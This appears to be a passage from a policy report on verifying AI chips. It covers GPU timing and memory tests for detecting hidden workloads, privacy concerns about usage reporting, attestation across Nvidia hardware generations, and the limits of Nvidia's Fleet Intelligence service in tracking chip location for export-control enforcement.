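*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* looks for evidence of use that does not depend on a TEE at all. Its researchers, at Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, distinguish four situations:

- the verifier trusts neither the host computer nor the GPU;
- the host has a TEE, but the GPU is untrusted;
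- both are in confidential mode, which still doesn't account for how the GPU's resources are used;
- the host is trusted, for example because it resists tampering, but the GPU is not.

They focus on the case where neither is trusted. The verifier sends the GPU a task and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should be late.

Three of their four tests keep part of the GPU busy with puzzles. One requires many guesses in parallel, another a long chain of steps that the GPU must do in order, and the third a series of large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI. The researchers ran the guessing and chain puzzles on a T4, a small older GPU, and the matrix puzzle on an H100, while language models were also running. Larger models generally delayed the answers more. On the T4, for example, a model using about 9 GB of memory slowed the guessing puzzle more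 than one using 2 GB.

Answering these puzzles on time leaves the owner less capacity for other work, so the tests could limit hidden work even if the chip's reports are false. However, running the tests continuously for ten minutes noticeably raised power use and slowed the language models.

In the fourth test, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments up to two minutes apart, asks for a calculation that needs scattered pieces of it. If the owner has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 measurements, the gap between response times in the two cases was more than 350 milliseconds. A 72-billion-parameter model was too big to fit beside the data, so it pushed some of the data out and visibly delayed the answers.

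This test used little power and barely slowed models that fitted in the remaining space. But it would leave an honest customer only about 20 GB of a standard H100's 80 GB of memory. The test is therefore best suited to chips that an owner says are idle, in reserve or running only small models, where it could be very useful. An owner could also have a second H100 answer the challenges, which the researchers accept. That would occupy the second chip instead, so the owner would gain nothing unless the regulator didn't know about that chip.

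The study sets no thresholds for passing or failing and gives no rates of false alarms or missed cheating. The 350-millisecond gap in the memory test is probably wide enough to remain detectable despite ordinary network delays. The puzzles produced overlapping ranges of times, so a regulator would need many answers before drawing a conclusion. Nobody has shown how the tests would work across a large cluster.

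### What a usage report would reveal

Companies have good reasons to dislike usage attestation. A competitor who learned how many operations a developer used last month could guess the size of the developer's next model, and the details of a training method may be worth more than the chips. O'Gara and colleagues add that governments and armed forces use the same hardware for secret work. They worry that leaks, or even the fear of them, could push rival developers to work faster and less carefully. A government that held a database of everyone's computing could also misuse it.

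O'Gara and colleagues would respond by monitoring only the largest systems and reporting as little as possible. They would also require that owners know about and consent to each disclosure, and would publish the mechanism's design so that outsiders could look for hidden reporting. A TEE can help limit what is reported, because it can run a check on private data and release only the result. For example, software that both the company and the regulator had inspected could add up the counters from 1,024 GPUs and sign a statement that the total was below 10^25, without revealing the total.

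This reply is strong for compute accounting, where the regulator may need only one bit of information, but weaker for claims about programs. A hash reveals almost nothing by itself, but it is useful only if someone the regulator trusts has read the program. According to Ansari, Heim and colleagues judged in a 2024 analysis that detailed workload verification was "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". O'Gara and colleagues are unsure whether classification could rely on performance counters or would require reading the GPU's memory, which holds the model.

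A foreign customer would also have to believe that the counter only counted. Flynn's warning that buyers would take "workload verification" to mean reports to Washington applies even to a well-designed meter. The remote-access rule already calls for data centres to provide the names and owners of their customers, which many data centres may find more intrusive than a meter.

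## How newly produced chips differ from those already installed

Chips that Nvidia has yet to design could include a tamper-resistant meter or a faster way to answer location challenges. GPUs already in data centres can be changed only through software, firmware or added equipment, all of which require the owner's cooperation.

A newly produced chip can belong to an older generation. In December 2025, when Blackwell was already Nvidia's flagship, President Trump said he would allow exports to China of the H200, an older Hopper chip, according to The Standard. A new H200 has the same circuits as one that has been running for a year. But before handing over the new one, Nvidia can load new firmware, add the chip to a registry and make the buyer agree to conditions. After the sale, it mostly needs the buyer's cooperation to do these things.

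### Four generations compared

| | Ampere (A100) | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device key for attestation | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential computing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attestation | Not in Fleet Intelligence | With confidential mode on | With confidential mode on or off | With confidential mode on or off |
| Protection across several GPUs | No | Without the NVLink encryption that Blackwell added | Up to eight GPUs, with encrypted NVLink | Not specified in the Fleet Intelligence documents |
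| Support in Fleet Intelligence | Monitoring only | Monitoring only | Monitoring and attestation | Monitoring and attestation |

Ampere is the hardest generation to classify. An Nvidia official told Reuters that Blackwell has more security features for attestation than Hopper or Ampere, but this does not establish whether an A100 contains a key that could sign a location challenge. The A100 has no confidential mode, so its owner cannot run the exchange that cloud customers use to check an H100.

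Hopper and Blackwell look similar in most rows of the table. Both have a key in their fuses and can attest in confidential mode. For a regulator, the important difference is that Blackwell can also attest with that mode off, so the owner does not need a special CPU or a confidential virtual machine for a basic identity check.

All of this applies only to Nvidia's hardware. A location requirement that also covered AMD's accelerators or Google's own AI chips would need other tools, and regulators would have to assess each maker's keys and firmware separately.

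### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence to help data-centre operators find overheating, faulty and idle GPUs. It first offered the service to selected customers under the name Nvidia GPU Health, then released it to everyone for free in May 2026. Nvidia's launch post and user guide describe a five-step process.

1. An administrator creates an enrolment token, installs a small program called an agent on each server, and uses the token to link the server to the company's account.
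2. The agent collects readings such as power, temperature, memory use and errors, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.
3. On GPUs that support attestation, the agent also asks for measurements of the firmware, which the GPU signs.
4. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, NRAS, which returns a pass or a fail.
5. The result appears on the customer's dashboard. The check runs once a day, or whenever the customer asks for it.

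The agent uses under 100 MB of memory and under 1% of the CPU, according to Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026), the page for its published code. It only reads data and cannot change the GPU's settings or switch it off, so a government could not use the service to shut down chips remotely.

The GPU signs only the firmware measurements. The other readings come from the driver and the operating system, which the owner controls. They include graphs of how busy each GPU has been, which a regulator interested in usage would want, but an owner could alter the data before the agent sent it. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects, but the code also gives a dishonest customer a complete description of the data to imitate.

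A pass therefore shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running firmware that Nvidia recognises. Fleet Intelligence cannot show even that for a Hopper chip, because the model and serial number it displays are unsigned values reported by the server's software. A smuggler might be able to enrol a thousand H100s already in China by running a program in Malaysia that made up plausible temperatures. Nvidia might notice that the readings looked artificial, but it could not check them cryptographically.

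### Why attestation starts with Blackwell

According to Nvidia's *DEB Installation*, attestation in Fleet Intelligence supports only Blackwell and newer GPUs, although Nvidia launched its attestation service in 2023 with support for the H100, a Hopper chip. This may be because Fleet Intelligence's attestation applies to systems that are not in confidential mode, while Hopper's established form of attestation works with that mode on.

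Nvidia does not say why it built the service this way. One likely reason is that confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, while operators want a monitoring tool largely to track their GPUs' performance. Many operators also have no reason to switch confidential mode on, because they run their own workloads on their own machines.

The H100 has a device key, so Hopper's inability to attest with confidential mode off must have another cause. Hopper might lack a circuit needed to produce a signed report outside that mode, or its firmware might block such reports. The Nvidia official's remark about Blackwell's extra security features suggests the limit is in hardware. But The Standard also reports that Nvidia was examining options for Hopper and Ampere, which it would be unlikely to do if the hardware ruled them all out.

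Nvidia's product choices played a part, whatever the technical limit. Nvidia could have offered Hopper owners attestation in confidential mode through the same dashboard, using a service it already ran. The company has continued to add support for older chips, but only for monitoring. Nvidia's *Releases*, the agent's change log, shows that version 1.3.0 added support for Ampere and Ada Lovelace (the generation that includes the L40), but lists no extension of attestation to older GPUs.

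A regulator could avoid this limit by requiring H100 owners to switch confidential mode on, then challenging the GPUs through the ordinary attestation exchange, without using Fleet Intelligence. That would produce signed evidence of identity from hardware already in service. Owners would lose the performance counters they use to tune their systems, and some would have to replace CPUs or rebuild their software.

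### Where the location comes from

Reuters and Nvidia's own documents describe the location feature differently. In December 2025, an Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would estimate a chip's location from the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, with accuracy comparable to that of other internet services. That is a modest standard, because users can often make ordinary internet services get their location wrong.

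In its public announcement that month, Nvidia described a dashboard that groups servers into "compute zones" by physical or cloud location. It said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, and did not mention timing.

According to Nvidia's documentation, customers decide which zone a server belongs to. In the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, an administrator selects machines on the dashboard and assigns them to a zone, which might stand for a data centre, a state or a country. In later versions, described in Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging*, the administrator sets the zone in the agent's configuration file, and the agent passes it to the service. Customers can still edit the zone's GPS coordinates on the dashboard. If a server appears in the wrong zone, they change the configuration file.

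The descriptions of how the agent works include no measurement of location either. Nvidia's *Architecture* follows the data from the GPU's sensors through health checks to the export step, and doesn't mention landmarks, delays or internet addresses. The code published in March 2026 has separate packages for attestation, enrolment and exporting data, but none named for location. This suggests that the agent doesn't measure location but doesn't prove it, because a package with a general name could contain a location step. The "machineinfo" package, for example, takes details of the server from an older monitoring program.

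Nvidia could also measure location from its own servers. The agent has to connect to them, and they could time the connection or look up the internet address it came from. Neither method would need to appear in the agent's code, so Reuters' account and the documents can both be right. Nvidia documents only the operator's declaration in detail, but one of its officials has described timing as a method.

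The GPU does not appear to sign any of this. In the documented process, it signs measurements of its firmware, and Nvidia's published list of fields in its attestation results includes no location field. The service displays a signed identity alongside an unsigned zone, with no cryptographic link between them.

If an owner moved 500 B200s from Johor to Shenzhen and left the zone set to Johor, each GPU would still sign its measurements correctly, NRAS would return a pass, and the dashboard would show 500 healthy GPUs in Malaysia. If Nvidia tried to check their location by looking up the internet address or timing the network connection, the owner could mislead it by forwarding the traffic through a rented server in Johor.

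Nvidia could close much of this gap on Blackwell. Its servers would have to send a new nonce, time the GPU's own signed reply and reject it if it took too long. The key, the signing function and the network of servers already exist, although Nvidia has not published how long a B200 takes to sign.

### What an update can fix

Installed chips may be unable to attest to their location or use for several reasons, which need very different remedies: the chip may lack the necessary hardware or firmware, confidential mode may be off, or the owner may be unwilling to take part.

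An update cannot add circuits to a chip. If the A100 has no key that can sign for an outside verifier, it can never answer a location challenge securely by itself. A regulator could instead attach a separate security module or a sealed enclosure, record a hardware fingerprint, or rely on inspectors. Usage attestation needs a tamper-resistant activity counter, which would probably also require new circuits, so even a Blackwell chip may be too old to support it.

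Firmware is easier to change. An H100 has a secret key and processors that can use it, but it may need a new command to respond to landmarks quickly and consistently. Nvidia could add the command in a signed firmware update and distribute it through its normal channels, but the owner would have to install it. If Nvidia withdrew its approval of the old firmware, a GPU still running it would fail attestation but could still train models.

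If confidential mode is off, the GPU may not need an update, because the owner can turn the mode on by changing a setting and resetting the GPU. The rest of the server can be a greater obstacle, since an H100 also needs a suitable CPU to use the mode. Blackwell can attest to its identity with the mode off, so identity checks avoid this problem, but evidence about which program ran would still depend on the CPU.

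An update cannot make an unwilling owner enrol, because the owner decides whether to install it. This is equally true of every generation, including future Nvidia chips, unless the chip comes with something that forces the owner to take part. An operating licence that expires would do so, but it would also allow chips to be shut down remotely, which Nvidia and many of its customers oppose.

For an honest owner of a recent GPU, most of the remaining work is in software. An A100 owner who wants to comply may have to wait for an inspector or buy extra equipment. Someone who has smuggled a B200 can leave its attestation hardware unused, even though it is the best that Nvidia sells.

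### Chips that never enrol

Fleet Intelligence started as an optional service, and smugglers had reason to decline it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that an opt-in tool was unlikely to be a meaningful control on smuggling. If Nvidia searched its dashboard and found no GPUs in China, that would show very little about GPUs outside the service.

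Nvidia often does not know whom to ask, because it sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that servers with Nvidia chips had reached China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the leak happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports his testimony that Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey the export controls but has very little visibility beyond those customers.

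Some diverted servers may never run outside China. In the indictment that the Department of Justice announced in March 2026, prosecutors described equipment passing through Taiwan and South-East Asia to China in unmarked boxes. They allege that about $510 million worth took this route within a few weeks in April and May 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). The agent runs on working servers, so it cannot detect a GPU that nobody has unpacked, and whoever switched the servers on in China would have no reason to install it.

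A legal duty to enrol and report makes a company's failure to do so stronger evidence of smuggling. Suppose 200 cloud companies have bought advanced GPUs, and five of them have sent theirs to China and will not enrol. If enrolment is voluntary and 100 of the honest companies do not enrol either, fewer than 5% of the 105 unenrolled companies are smugglers. If a legal duty persuades all but ten of the honest companies to enrol, a third of the 15 unenrolled companies are smugglers, and an agency with a few inspectors could visit all 15.

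The duty to report has to start with the sale. The regulator needs a list of the chips it expects reports from and a deadline for the first report, such as 30 days after delivery. Reports from the servers in the unmarked boxes would then have become overdue even though the agent had never run on them. The Chip Security Act might eventually provide such a rule, although its June 2026 text leaves reporting duties to the Commerce Department.

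Some chips that stop reporting will have honest owners, and the verification service can also fail. Intel warns that its Trust Authority returns no attestation token if NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is unavailable, and that a long delay may let the nonce expire. A regulator should therefore wait for several missed reports and check for a known outage before suspecting the owner.

A refused inspection can justify action before anyone has proved diversion, as happened with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation in the United States and Singapore. Huang had said earlier that Nvidia examined all of the company's sites and counted every unit, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). At the Senate hearing, he said that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, after which Nvidia's general counsel put it on a no-sale list.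 Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The refusal was enough to stop further sales, but it did not reveal what was in the boxes or bring back any chips already delivered.

Smugglers can stay silent under a voluntary reporting scheme, but under a compulsory one they have to send false reports or risk attention by not reporting. Each false Blackwell identity needs a genuine GPU's signature or a stolen key, although a false location may only require editing a configuration file. Fleet Intelligence doesn't require a signature from Hopper GPUs, so invented readings might be enough. Compulsory reporting would therefore produce better evidence from newer chips than from Hopper, unless the rule also required Hopper owners to attest in confidential mode.

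### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies

Nvidia began making enrolment compulsory before Congress did. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in South-East Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferential access to its chips. The service remained voluntary elsewhere, and it was unclear whether existing partners in South-East Asia had to join.

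On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to answer questions in the House, Nvidia widened the policy to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. According to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, Nvidia said customers can use the service to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where the chips are. Nvidia also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

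On that account, customers verify the chips and present the results to the auditor. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* instead describes Nvidia as verifying them. Bloomberg's earlier report supports the first account. It said the tool did not by default require customers to share locations with Nvidia or the American government, and an Nvidia spokesperson had said that regulators who wanted data would contact users directly.

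The difference affects how much an auditor can rely on the records. A customer who prepares the evidence can correct a mistaken zone label, or falsify one, before the auditor sees it. The customer can also choose how long the service keeps its data (365 days by default), and a shorter period might leave an auditor without the history needed to notice that a group of GPUs had disappeared. BIS would get stronger evidence if Nvidia sent it the attestation results directly, along with the times and network addresses recorded by Nvidia's servers, but customers would probably object to that much more strongly.

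TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will verify location during audits. Nvidia also has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalty a company would face for ignoring it. The published wording does not specify whether a neocloud must enrol GPUs it bought years ago or only those in new orders. For installed chips, this may matter more than any technical feature of the software.

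Nvidia can influence existing owners mainly because they want to buy more chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval there. Other legitimate businesses that want to keep ordering chips will probably do the same, but the threat of losing future orders has much less effect on a shell company that plans to resell one large shipment and disappear.

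### How much of the installed fleet the service covers

Nvidia said on 30 November that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs in the field, according to Business Standard. That shows that the software works at scale, but it is a small part of the total. Nvidia says a single planned American supercomputer, Solstice, will contain 100,000 Blackwell GPUs.

Two groups of GPUs are enough to estimate an upper limit on the share of working GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers. Nvidia said in its launch post that its own DGX Cloud service runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which means at least 200,000. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Together these groups come to at least 650,000, so Fleet Intelligence would cover no more than about 15%. The real share must be far lower, because neither group includes most of the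 GPUs that large American technology companies run for themselves and their customers.

The figure also includes both GPUs that can sign their measurements and GPUs that the service only monitors, and Nvidia's statement does not say how many there are of each. If half of the 100,000 were Hopper or older, only about 50,000 could give signed evidence of their identity through the service.

A low global share would matter less if the service covered nearly all the GPUs where smugglers operate. An American cloud company that leaves the agent off its servers in Texas creates little risk of diversion, but one missing shipment in Malaysia could involve thousands of chips. BIS would learn more from knowing what percentage of the GPUs sold to foreign neoclouds is enrolled, and which buyers have not enrolled, than from the global share.
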